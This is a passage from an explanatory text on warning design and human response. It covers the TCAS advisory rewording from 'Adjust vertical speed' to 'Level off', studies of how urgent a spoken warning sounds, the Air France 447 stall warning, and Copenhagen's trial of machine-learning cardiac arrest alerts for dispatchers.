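The type of display may have contributed. AeroSafety World describes the wrong-way manoeuvres as a problem for crews whose TCAS commands appeared on a vertical speed display. These pilots had to work out whether to raise or lower the nose to move the needle into the green, a step that a display of nose angles removes. Under time pressure, they had more need of a spoken direction, which "Adjust vertical speed" did not give.

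Monitoring in Europe found as many as 23 wrong responses to the message in a year, according to IFALPA. This count covers only recorded and reported events, so the true number may have been higher. IFALPA does not give the number of times pilots heard the message that year, so the error rate cannot be calculated. AeroSafety World reports that "adjust" messages made up nearly two-thirds of resolution advisories in European airspace and occurred mainly as aircraft approached their assigned levels.

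European specialists said that training alone had not solved the problem. American officials were less convinced that new software was worth the cost. In December 2008, John Marksteiner of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) argued that it was too early to set a date for requiring the upgrade worldwide. He asked whether teaching pilots what "adjust" meant would be enough, or whether pilots could avoid many advisories by climbing and descending more slowly near their assigned levels.

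The two sides may have disagreed partly because their airspace differed. An analysis of 992 encounters with advisories around Boston found that only 92, about 9%, began with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". An ambiguous message causes less harm where pilots rarely hear it, although they also get less practice interpreting it.

### "Level off, level off"

Version 7.1 replaced the message with "Level off, level off", among other changes. The new phrase matches a manoeuvre that pilots perform on every flight. New airliners flying in the European Union needed version 7.1 from 1 March 2012, and older ones had until 1 December 2015 to switch.

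| | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken command | "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" | "Level off, level off" |
| Target for a first advisory | 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 ft/min | 0 ft/min |
| Target when an earlier "Climb" or "Descend" weakens | 0 ft/min | 0 ft/min |

Version 7.1 changed the target of first advisories as well as their wording. Pilots now had to level off instead of finding the right one of four speeds on the display, and levelling off separated the aircraft faster than only reducing vertical speed. The upgrade also improved the rules for reversing a command when the other aircraft failed to cooperate. A weakness in the earlier rules had contributed to the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol estimated that prompt adoption of the upgrade would cut the risk of collision by a factor of four, from the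 equivalent of one collision every three years. That estimate covers the whole upgrade, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new wording.

Chludzinski's simulations come close to isolating the effect of the new manoeuvre, the other half of the change. The FAA generated about 8.4 million encounters between two aircraft, timing their movements to create the worst situations for TCAS. An encounter counted as a near miss if the aircraft passed with less than 100 feet of vertical separation. Chludzinski compared the outcomes under the two versions and traced the differences to specific software changes.

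In the 8.4 million simulated encounters, the switch from "adjust" to "level off" prevented 60 near misses and caused 17. The encounters were designed to make TCAS fail, so these numbers do not estimate how often the change would help on real flights. In 40 of the 60, one simulated pilot ignored the advisory. The stricter command helped in most of those 40 because it let TCAS detect the lack of response sooner and give the other aircraft a new command in time. The other 20 involved an aircraft without TCAS. In the encounters that Chludzinski examined in depth, the switch made no difference when both pilots obeyed perfectly.

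The simulated pilots either followed the advisory exactly or ignored it, so none could misunderstand the words. The benefit in the simulation came entirely from the new target and its effect on later commands. "Level off" was chosen mainly because it was expected to be easier to understand, but the simulation can't show whether it is.

Weakening advisories, which appear when a "Climb" or "Descend" command has already produced enough separation, are a better test of the wording. The target was 0 feet per minute under both versions, so only the phrase changed. Comparing pilots' errors on these advisories before and after the upgrade would leave fewer other explanations for any difference, though crews also received new training with version 7.1.

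### How pilots respond now

The best evidence from after the change is *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a Eurocontrol study of a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. Of the 1,176 first advisories it examined, all lasting at least eight seconds, 759 (65%) were "Level off", about the same share as "adjust" messages once had.

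Michalski and Drozdowski scored the responses in two ways and got very different results. Method A compared the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the required speed. By this measure, pilots flew 315 of the 759 "Level off" advisories (42%) in the opposite direction, which would suggest that the rewording had failed badly.

Method B allowed for the time an aircraft needs to respond. Pilots get five seconds to react, and a normal manoeuvre then changes vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute each second. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute would still be climbing at about 650 after eight seconds, even if the pilot responded correctly. Method B counted a response as opposite only if the pilot changed vertical speed in the wrong direction. One pilot out of 759 did so.

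| Advisory | Number | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Climb" | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| "Descend" | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| "Level off" | 759 | 63% | 28% | 4% | 0.1% | 5% |

The table shows Method B's results after eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses, but say they would need data recorded on board to confirm this. Their own figures support the suspicion. When they waited 16 seconds instead of eight to check responses to advisories to stop climbing, Method A's share of opposite responses fell from 42% to 14%, so many pilots who seemed to be disobeying were probably responding late.

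The drop from 23 wrong responses to one in a year of radar data is encouraging evidence for the change as a whole. It is weaker evidence for the new wording, because the manoeuvre and the training changed too. The two figures are also hard to compare, since they came from different methods and may cover different amounts of traffic. The radar study excluded advisories shorter than eight seconds and assumed that every aircraft had version 7.1.

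Clear wording may not be enough to make pilots comply. "Climb" and "Descend" both name a direction, yet nearly a quarter of pilots made no detectable response to them within eight seconds. The study did not investigate why. A common explanation is that pilots at low altitude see the other aircraft and decide for themselves, but pilots also failed to follow many advisories at high altitude. Crews told to "Level off" were usually about to do so anyway, whereas "Climb" may require a crew to abandon a descent. Pilots may therefore comply with "Level off" more often partly because it is easier to follow.

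The new command has also led to errors. ACAS II Bulletin's *"Level off, level off" RA* (2014), a Eurocontrol newsletter for pilots, reports that some crews overreacted by going from a climb into a descent, or the reverse, sometimes at significant speed. This created a risk of conflict with a third aircraft. These crews understood which way to correct, but they did not level off as the command plainly required.

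Opposite responses also still occur. EUROCONTROL's *Level Off RA not followed* (2022) describes a descending crew who received "Level off" and descended faster, reaching 2,700 feet per minute. The aircraft passed 1,035 feet apart vertically, compared with an estimated 1,293 feet if the crew had levelled off. The crew did not realise their error, and only the investigation found it. Pilots' own reports would have missed it, and may have missed similar errors under the old wording.

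### How urgent a voice sounds

The TCAS upgrade changed the words pilots heard but did not test how the voice should sound. Psychologists have studied that separately, often by asking people to rate how urgent a warning seems.

In *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings* (2000), Weedon, Hellier and colleagues had people rate recordings of signal words, the single words that introduce a warning and indicate its seriousness. A speaker said them in an urgent, non-urgent or monotone style, and the ratings differed significantly between styles. The researchers then measured the acoustic differences between the recordings and built them into synthetic speech. In a second experiment, listeners' ratings of the synthetic words differed as predicted. A designer can therefore make a synthetic voice sound more urgent by changing a few properties of the sound but not the word. Hellier, Edworthy and colleagues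 published closely related work on signal words and speaking style in 2002.

Reviewing earlier research, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017) report that people perceive "danger" as more urgent than "attention", and that an urgent intonation makes phrases seem more urgent. A designer who wants to signal a minor problem could therefore use a milder word, a calmer voice or both.

Speed of speech is one of the easiest properties to control. Hellier, Weedon and colleagues, in *Using Psychophysics to Design Speech Warnings*, had a computer speak "deadly", "danger", "warning", "caution" and "note" at different speeds. Listeners gave each a number in proportion to how urgent it seemed. The researchers modelled the ratings with Stevens's power law, a standard formula relating a physical quantity to how strongly people perceive it:

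*U* = *k* × *S*<sup>*n*</sup>

Here *U* is the rated urgency, *S* is the speed and *k* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent *n* measures how sensitive the ratings are to speed. Doubling the speed would double the rated urgency if *n* were 1, but raise it by only about 41% if *n* were 0.5. Once *n* has been measured, a designer could calculate how much to speed up a warning to make it seem twice as urgent.

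Findings on the speaker's sex are less consistent. In a study reported by Times Higher Education, Walters and Edworthy asked undergraduates to rate words spoken in different voices, and both men and women found a fearful female voice the most urgent. But in an experiment described by Encyclopedia.pub, knowing the speaker's sex had no effect on the ratings, and acoustic properties explained the differences between voices. Women's voices usually have a higher pitch and a wider range, which may help them convey different degrees of urgency.

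### Speed and correctness

A warning that sounds urgent in a quiet room may not help a busy pilot respond faster. In *Effects of Talker Sex and Voice Style of Verbal Cockpit Warnings*, Arrabito (2009) measured performance instead of ratings by having participants identify spoken warnings while doing a visual task. A male and a female actor recorded each warning in a monotone, an urgent voice and a whisper.

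*Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit* (2016), an article from Defence Research and Development Canada, where Arrabito worked, summarises the two experiments. In quiet, people responded fastest to the monotone and urgent voices, whoever was speaking. When the second experiment added a babble of voices to imitate radio traffic, listeners of both sexes responded fastest and most often correctly to the male actor's monotone and urgent warnings.

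The monotone therefore did about as well as the urgent voice, even though speaking style changed the ratings in Weedon and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps listeners already knew they had to respond to every warning, so they did not need an urgent voice to recognize that it mattered. Urgency might make more difference to an operator who is deciding whether to interrupt other work.

The experiment used only one actor of each sex, so the male voice's advantage may reflect a difference between those two people rather than between men and women. The male actor's voice may have stood out better from that particular babble. Arrabito himself warned against drawing a general conclusion about which voice is better.

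His earlier results also show that such a finding can easily change between similar experiments. In *The Relation Of Vocal Emotions And Gender To Convey Urgency*, a preliminary report on a similar experiment in quiet conditions, 26 women and 26 men heard six cockpit warnings while tracking a target on a screen. They identified 97.3% of the warnings correctly and responded 45 milliseconds faster to the female speaker. Responses to an emotional voice were fastest on average, but not significantly faster than responses to the other styles. In the later experiment in quiet conditions, the speaker's sex made no difference.

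Forty-five milliseconds is also a small gain. Arrabito compared it with 60 milliseconds, which might be enough to save a fighter pilot flying very close to the ground. An airline pilot has five seconds to begin responding to a first TCAS advisory, so 45 milliseconds is less than 1% of the time available, and removing doubt about which way to go could save far more.

Perceived urgency can work against safety if designers assign it badly. Arrabito's team also flew in Canadian military Griffon helicopters and asked pilots about their non-verbal warnings. According to Defence Research and Development Canada, the pilots said the most urgent-sounding warnings were the least important. Some important warnings were too quiet to attract attention. A crew facing two problems at once needs to know which to deal with first, so making every warning louder would not have fixed this.

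These experiments cover only part of what a spoken warning must do. Arrabito's listeners expected warnings and had to answer them, unlike the crew of Air France 447, who did not respond to their spoken stall warning. In the preliminary experiment, the listeners answered by pressing a button labelled with the word they had heard. A pilot could pass that test with "Adjust vertical speed" and still not know whether to climb faster or slower.

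## The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. A synthetic voice had repeated "stall" continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The fullest account is the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents.

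### The warning and what it meant

Pilots call the angle at which a wing meets the air the angle of attack. When this angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot lowers the nose, which reduces the angle.

On the A330, the stall warning consists of a voice saying "Stall, stall", a harsh, cricket-like chirp and a light that also comes on in many other emergencies. A computer triggers the warning when the angle of attack exceeds a limit that varies with speed. The pilots' displays do not show this angle.

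Normally the flight computers keep the angle of attack below the point of stalling, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. If they lose reliable airspeed readings, they drop this protection and only the stall warning remains. In cruise, the angle is about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggers the warning. *FDR Chronology*, an appendix of flight-recorder data, lists angles between about 2 and 3 degrees shortly before the trouble began. Turbulence alone can raise the angle enough to set off the warning.

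### From lost airspeed to impact

The captain had left the cockpit to rest. One co-pilot was flying from the right-hand seat, while a more experienced one monitored from the left. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later.

| Time (UTC) | Events in the cockpit | Stall warning |
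|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and raises the nose. | Silent |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | The monitoring pilot asks "What is that?" at about this time. | Two bursts of less than a second each |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds". He soon asks his colleague several times to descend. | Silent |
| 2:10:51 | The pilot flying applies full thrust and raises the nose. The aircraft climbs to about 38,000 feet, then falls. | Starts, and continues for 54 seconds |
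| 2:11:37 | The monitoring pilot takes control, but his colleague takes it back almost at once. | Sounding |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. | Stops within seconds |
| 2:12:02 | The pilot flying says "I have no more displays". About 15 seconds later he lowers the nose. | Restarts after he lowers the nose |
| 2:13:32 | The pilot flying says they are about to reach 10,000 feet. Both pilots then move their sticks at once. | On and off |
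| 2:14:17 | A separate warning of the approaching surface says "sink rate", then "pull up". | On and off |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end. | |

The loss of airspeed readings was brief. The left-hand display was correct again before the long warning began, and all three speed displays agreed about 15 seconds into it. They showed 185 knots, far below the 275 knots of normal cruise. For most of the 54-second warning, the pilots therefore had accurate readings of their low speed, though by then they had good reason to distrust them.

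BEA's chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said that a "straightforward pitch-down input" after the first vibrations would have been enough for the crew to recover, according to AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012). By the time the captain returned, it was probably too late.

### Why the warning stopped in a stall

The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. The computers were therefore designed to discard the readings when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, partly to prevent false warnings. The stall warning could not sound without a valid angle. The computers also treated the speeds themselves as invalid below 30 knots, according to BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447 on 1st June 2009* (2011).

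The aircraft was moving much faster than 60 knots. Pitot probes point forward, so they read too low when the air meets them from a steep angle below. The last recorded values were a ground speed of 107 knots and a descent rate of 10,912 feet per minute, or about 108 knots. If wind is ignored, the aircraft was travelling at about 150 knots along a path sloping down at 45 degrees.

The 60-knot rule could make the warning seem to respond backwards:

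1. The pilot holds the nose up. The angle of attack passes 40 degrees, the measured speeds fall below 60 knots and the voice stops.
2. He lowers the nose, which is the correct action. The measured speeds rise, the computers accept the angle readings again and the voice returns, because the angle is still above 35 degrees.
3. He raises the nose. The measured speeds fall and the voice stops again.

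The aircraft remained stalled throughout, but a pilot guided by the voice could think that the danger had passed at step 1, that he had caused a stall at step 2 and that he had corrected it at step 3. The word "stall" was an interpretation of a sensor reading, whereas silence meant only that the computers had no valid angle. It did not mean that the stall had ended, just as the quiet GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty did not mean that the ship was on course.

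Designers could instead keep a warning on until a valid reading shows that the danger is over. That would have prevented the misleading silence, but a warning set off by a faulty sensor might continue for the rest of the flight.

It is unclear how much the rule misled this crew. After the long warning ended, the voice restarted ten times, and BEA matched only two with a nose-up input from the pilot flying. The rule also can't explain the crew's response during the first 54 seconds, when the warning sounded continuously and recovery was still possible for at least part of that time. The rule may have hindered the captain more. BEA believes he heard the warning as he approached the cockpit, but it stopped within seconds of his arrival.

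Faulty speed data probably also cut short the first two bursts of the warning. The computer used speed to calculate the angle of attack at which the warning sounded, and when the iced probes all read too low, that limit rose to about 10 degrees. BEA calculates that the first burst should have lasted about five seconds instead of one. A longer warning might have been harder to dismiss as a glitch.

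### Why the pilots may not have responded

The recorders captured cockpit sounds and the pilots' actions, but not what the pilots noticed or believed. Each of the BEA's explanations therefore combines recorded or documented facts with inference.

The pilots were dealing with rapidly changing failure messages, unreliable instruments and an aircraft that was hard to control. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. BEA cites laboratory studies in which people favoured sight over sound when the two conflicted. AIN reports that Sébastien David, who led the human-factors group, suggested that the pilots' brains may have failed to process the warning. David's suggestion is an inference, and it fits the monitoring pilot better than the pilot flying. The monitoring pilot was busy calling the captain, and sent five call signals in 17 seconds. The pilot flying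 applied full thrust shortly after the warning began, which BEA thinks was probably a response to it.

The recording contains two short bursts of the stall warning. "What is that?" may refer to them, but BEA can only infer that the pilots dismissed them. Other crews' experience makes this plausible. BEA studied 13 earlier events in which A330s or the similar A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, and found stall warnings in nine. Turbulence and the loss of the normal protection explained these warnings, and only one followed a distinct control input. In interviews and reports covering 17 similar events, many crews said they had thought the warning didn't fit their situation.

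These were nuisance alarms more than false ones, because the angle of attack had exceeded the limit. A pilot who knew this record might reasonably have doubted a one-second warning, but doubting one that lasted 54 seconds and came with strong vibrations is harder to justify.

Other crews sometimes acted on the warning. In the 13 events, crews made five deliberate descents after it sounded. In a separate case in 2003, the pilots of a TAM Airlines A330 pulled the nose up sharply after their probes iced over, much as the Air France pilot did. The stall warning sounded several times, and in response they pushed the nose down hard. Their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Even a startled crew could evidently respond correctly to the warning, though a single case can't show why one crew did and another did not.

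The co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, when they knew the warning was coming. They had no high-altitude training in flying by hand, according to BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011). The procedure for a stall warning just after take-off was full thrust with the nose 12.5 degrees up. BEA suggests that the pilot flying may have remembered this and tried it at 37,500 feet, where his engines had too little spare power for it to work. If so, he believed the warning but responded wrongly, like the crews who climbed faster on hearing "Adjust vertical speed".

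**Signs of excessive speed.** Near the end of the long warning, the pilot flying said "I have the impression we have speed". He then reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, panels that slow the aircraft. This is good evidence that he feared flying too fast by then, and three cues may have contributed to that fear. A failure message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The stall caused vibrations, which pilots also learned in training to associate with excessive speed. BEA's reconstruction shows that an arrow on the speed display indicated acceleration at about the time the warning started, then deceleration. He used full thrust when the warning began, which suggests that he did not yet think the aircraft was too fast.

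The flight director, a pair of green bars showing the recommended attitude, may have encouraged him further to raise the nose. It reappeared four seconds before the long warning and indicated a slight climb. BEA reconstructed the bars' position from recorded data, but could not establish that he followed them. He may also have believed that the aircraft couldn't stall. That would have been true if the normal protection had still been working, but his colleague had announced its loss about half a minute earlier.

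### What a more urgent voice could have changed

The warning was already clear and urgent. It repeated the word "stall", which every pilot learns in basic training, and followed it with a harsh sound. Making it louder or faster might have helped if the pilots had not noticed it, but would have helped much less if they had heard it and thought it was wrong, or had believed it but remembered the wrong procedure. Urgent speaking styles raised listeners' ratings in the laboratory, but those listeners did not have to weigh the warning against a strong belief that something else was happening.

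BEA writes that crews must grant the warning some "legitimacy" before they can recognise a stall. Independent evidence could give it that legitimacy. As the aircraft fell, its nose was up about 15 degrees and its engines were near full power, yet it was losing about 10,000 feet per minute. An aircraft in that state is almost certainly stalled. The pilots would have had to combine several readings to see this, and they had already lost confidence in their instruments. A display of the angle of attack would have given them the same information in one place.

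Petrov also rejected an urgent message that did not fit his beliefs, but he knew the software well and had a visual check to support him. The Air France pilots had little experience with the stall warning and no simple way to check it, so they could not easily tell whether turbulence had briefly triggered it or a real stall was beginning.

### Recommendations and changes

BEA asked EASA to review how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low, and to determine when a dedicated visual signal should accompany the sound. It made the second request because the display of minimum speeds had disappeared, leaving the pilots with no specific visual sign of a stall. It also wanted the flight director to disappear or give suitable guidance whenever the warning sounds. In 2011 it had already asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display.

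BEA's list of changes made by July 2012 includes no changes to the stall warning itself, as BEA published its recommendations on the sound and the visual signal only that month. The earliest changes concerned the probes and training. By 11 June 2009, Air France had replaced the Pitot probe model used on flight 447 on all its A330s and A340s, and EASA later prohibited that model on both types.

That summer, Air France gave its pilots an extra simulator session that included high-altitude flight without the normal protection and an approach to a stall with the warning sounding. In September, Airbus recommended that airlines practise flying by hand at high altitude. BEA asked EASA in 2011 to make regular stall exercises mandatory, including at high altitude, and the FAA prepared non-binding guidance on stall training.

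More practice may not be enough if pilots always know what is coming. BEA therefore also asked EASA to ensure that training scenarios included surprise. A pilot who starts a simulator session expecting a stall can practise the recovery, but doesn't have to decide whether to believe the warning.

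## Cardiac arrest alerts at the Copenhagen emergency line

From September 2018 to December 2019, Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested software that analysed calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers received the alerts on some calls but not on others. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) found that the alerts made no significant difference to how often or how quickly dispatchers recognised an arrest.

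### The call and the alert

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood and the patient loses consciousness, so the caller is always someone else. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions (CPR) while the ambulance is coming. Every minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival, but an arrest is hard to recognise over the telephone. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) lists obstacles that earlier research had identified, including the caller's emotional state and agonal breathing, the gasping that can continue after the heart has stopped.

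Copenhagen's dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of further training. During each call, the software recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. According to *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), which Blomberg and Christensen co-wrote, the alert showed neither the words that had triggered it nor a confidence level. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle immediately. According to the same article, the protocol also called for asking the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing.

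In 108,607 recorded calls, the software had identified 84.1% of the arrests, with a median time of 44 seconds, while dispatchers had identified 72.5%, with a median time of 54 seconds (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*).

### Who entered the trial

The software processed 169,049 calls during the trial and flagged 5,847 as suspected arrests, of which 5,242 were eligible. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 of these, chosen by a random number generator. In the other 2,661, the software only recorded when the alert would have appeared. The same dispatchers handled both groups and could not tell a call with a withheld alert from one that had not triggered an alert.

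Blomberg and colleagues then excluded 4,588 calls. Most were false alerts, where the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry did not confirm an arrest. The trial's main question was how often dispatchers recognised arrests, so calls without an arrest couldn't help answer it. The researchers also excluded repeat calls about the same incident, arrests that ambulance crews witnessed and cases where someone had started CPR before calling. Excluding cases after randomisation can bias a trial, but the alert could hardly have affected whether the patient's heart had stopped. The main analysis covered the remaining 654 arrests.

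| | Alert shown | Alert withheld | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 | |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% | .47 |

*P* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *P* is below .05. By a simple calculation from the counts, the alert's plausible effect on recognition ranges from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

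The trial also tested the alert only on arrests that the software had detected. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests in the period, but 90.5% of the software-detected arrests in the group without alerts. An arrest that is clear enough for the software to detect is probably clear to most dispatchers too.

### Why most alerts were false

Only 17.8% of the alerts were true (the positive predictive value), although the software detected 85.0% of arrests (its sensitivity) and correctly left 97.4% of other calls unflagged (its specificity). As in the invented missile-warning example, most alerts were false because real events were rare, with 1,110 arrests in 169,049 calls.

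The software flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 arrests (about 944 calls) and 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls (about 4,366). So 17.8% of its roughly 5,310 alerts were true. The right-hand column below shows how the same software would perform on the same number of calls if there were ten times as many arrests.

| | Actual frequency | Arrests ten times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 1,110 | 11,100 |
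| Other calls | 167,939 | 157,949 |
| True alerts | 944 | 9,435 |
| False alerts | 4,366 | 4,107 |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 69.7% |

In the first situation, more than four in five alerts would be wrong. In the second, more than two in three would be right, and a dispatcher might well conclude that someone had improved the software. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that warnings often have low predictive value even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

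Overall accuracy is a misleading measure for such a rare event. The software was right on about 97.3% of calls, but a program that never raised an alert would have been right on 99.3%. An alert was still worth attention, because it raised the chance that a call concerned an arrest from 0.7% to 17.8%, a 27-fold increase.

The software found more arrests than the dispatchers, which Blomberg and colleagues describe as surpassing human recognition, but it also raised many more false alarms. Dispatchers had a specificity of 99.6%, and 55.8% of the arrests they suspected were real. The *d′* score used in the periscope experiment accounts for both missed arrests and false alarms. Here it is about 3.0 for the software and 3.4 for the dispatchers. By that measure, which assumes a simplified model of how such judgements vary, the dispatchers were better at telling arrests from other calls, and the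 software found more arrests because its threshold was lower.

A low threshold can still be the right choice. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full cardiac arrest responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. They would have sent 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens. Whether recognising 54 more arrests justifies that increase depends partly on how often those ambulances would have been needed elsewhere.

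### Crying wolf

People who hear many false alarms may respond to later ones slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Ruskin and colleagues write that it is especially troublesome under heavy workload, when operators have no time to assess an alarm's reliability. A related problem in hospitals is called alarm fatigue. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. The Therac-25's routine stops had a similar effect on its operators.

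Reducing the number of alarms seems to help people respond to them. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 participants worked with a patient monitor's default settings and 15 with alarm limits adjusted to the patient's condition. The group with adjusted limits had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them.

Many people respond to doubtful alarms in proportion to how often they expect them to be true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found this pattern in about 90% of their participants. The others used an all-or-none strategy.

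Matching works badly unless the operator can tell which alerts are more likely to be true. Suppose a dispatcher responds to 18 of every 100 Copenhagen alerts, chosen at random. About three of those 18 would be arrests, and the dispatcher would miss about 15 others. Responding to all 100 is better if a missed arrest is more than 4.6 times as bad as an unnecessary response. Below that ratio, responding to none is better.

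False alarms and misses also affect operators differently. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Three of the four groups had an aid that announced failures in a synthetic voice, and they knew whether it was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

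| Aid | Errors in 80 trials | Response time when the failure triggered an alarm | Detection score (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with a perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms, and they were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

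Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance suggests that false alarms should affect only what people do when an alarm sounds. The students whose aid gave false alarms had no reason to watch the gauge while the aid was silent, since it never missed a failure. Yet even during silence they tracked the target worse than the perfect-aid group, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses, unlike false alarms, did not affect both compliance and reliance. Students with the miss-prone aid watched the gauge more closely but responded to the aid's alarms as fast as the perfect-aid group did. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage general trust more because people notice them more easily. The groups had only eight students each, and Ruskin and colleagues cite later work by Rice (2009) in which both kinds of error affected both compliance and reliance.

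About 56% of the alarms from the aid prone to false alarms were true, three times the share in Copenhagen. If the cry-wolf effect depended only on the share of true alarms, the Copenhagen dispatchers would have ignored the alerts almost completely.

### Evidence from working operators

Frequent false alarms do not always lead operators to ignore true ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely than others to ignore a true alert or respond to it late. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

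Given this finding, a low response rate need not mean that operators distrust the alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* examined alerts at several kinds of facility and found that controllers did not respond to most of them. Many of those alerts were very brief, however, and a controller who has already turned an aircraft has nothing left to do when the alert comes.

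People may also ignore reliable warnings when they can see the hazard for themselves. In one experiment from *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a 2026 study of road scenes, participants ignored warnings of both high and low reliability. In some earlier driving studies, compliance fell as false alarms increased, while in others it stayed about the same.

Controllers and drivers have direct evidence of the danger, and so do dispatchers, who can hear the caller. Dixon's students did too, but reading the gauge took effort and drew their attention away from the target. The cry-wolf effect may therefore depend on how easily operators can judge the situation without the alarm.

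### Why the alerts made so little difference

No empirical study has examined why the Copenhagen dispatchers did not follow the alerts more closely, as Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*. But the trial's figures make some explanations more likely than others.

Dispatchers had little room to improve, which is probably the main reason the trial found no significant improvement in recognition. Blomberg and colleagues chose the size of the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, because the software had outperformed dispatchers by about that much on recorded calls. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have improved on that by only 9.5 points.

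It doesn't explain why dispatchers were no faster. On average, the alert appeared 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest. When the software withheld the alert, they recognised the arrest 22 seconds after the software detected it. Dispatchers could have saved about 20 seconds by acting on the alert at once, but they saved almost none of it. Perhaps they used the time to ask again about consciousness and breathing, as the protocol required. A frightened caller could easily take 20 seconds to check and answer, and the dispatcher may have been about to ask anyway.

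Distrust may also have contributed. More than four in five alerts were false, so a dispatcher who waited for confirmation trusted them about as much as their accuracy warranted. The best evidence of too little trust is the 22 arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise despite an alert on the screen. Nobody can tell how many of the 296 recognised arrests the alerts helped with, so the published results do not establish Amann and colleagues' stronger claim that dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts.

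Fatigue from the number of alerts seems less likely. The trial displayed about five eligible alerts a day across the whole centre, and about one of them was for a real arrest. Some of the false alerts were also plausible. Dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the calls that triggered false alerts, whether or not the alert was shown, so they evidently considered many of those patients seriously ill.

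It is harder to assess how much it mattered that the alerts came without reasons. Amann and colleagues argue that a dispatcher who disagreed with an alert could only obey or ignore it, because they had no way to judge whether it was right in that case. They suggest highlighting the words that influenced the software most. A dispatcher might then notice that a phrase they had dismissed earlier in the call had become important, or that the software had reacted to something irrelevant.

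However, in some experiments, explanations did not make people more likely to follow a system and even made its mistakes harder to recognise. Explanations of complex software are often approximations and can misrepresent how it reached its result. Dispatchers would also have to read them while talking to someone in distress. They might have time to use a short highlighted phrase such as "making a snoring noise", but not a paragraph.

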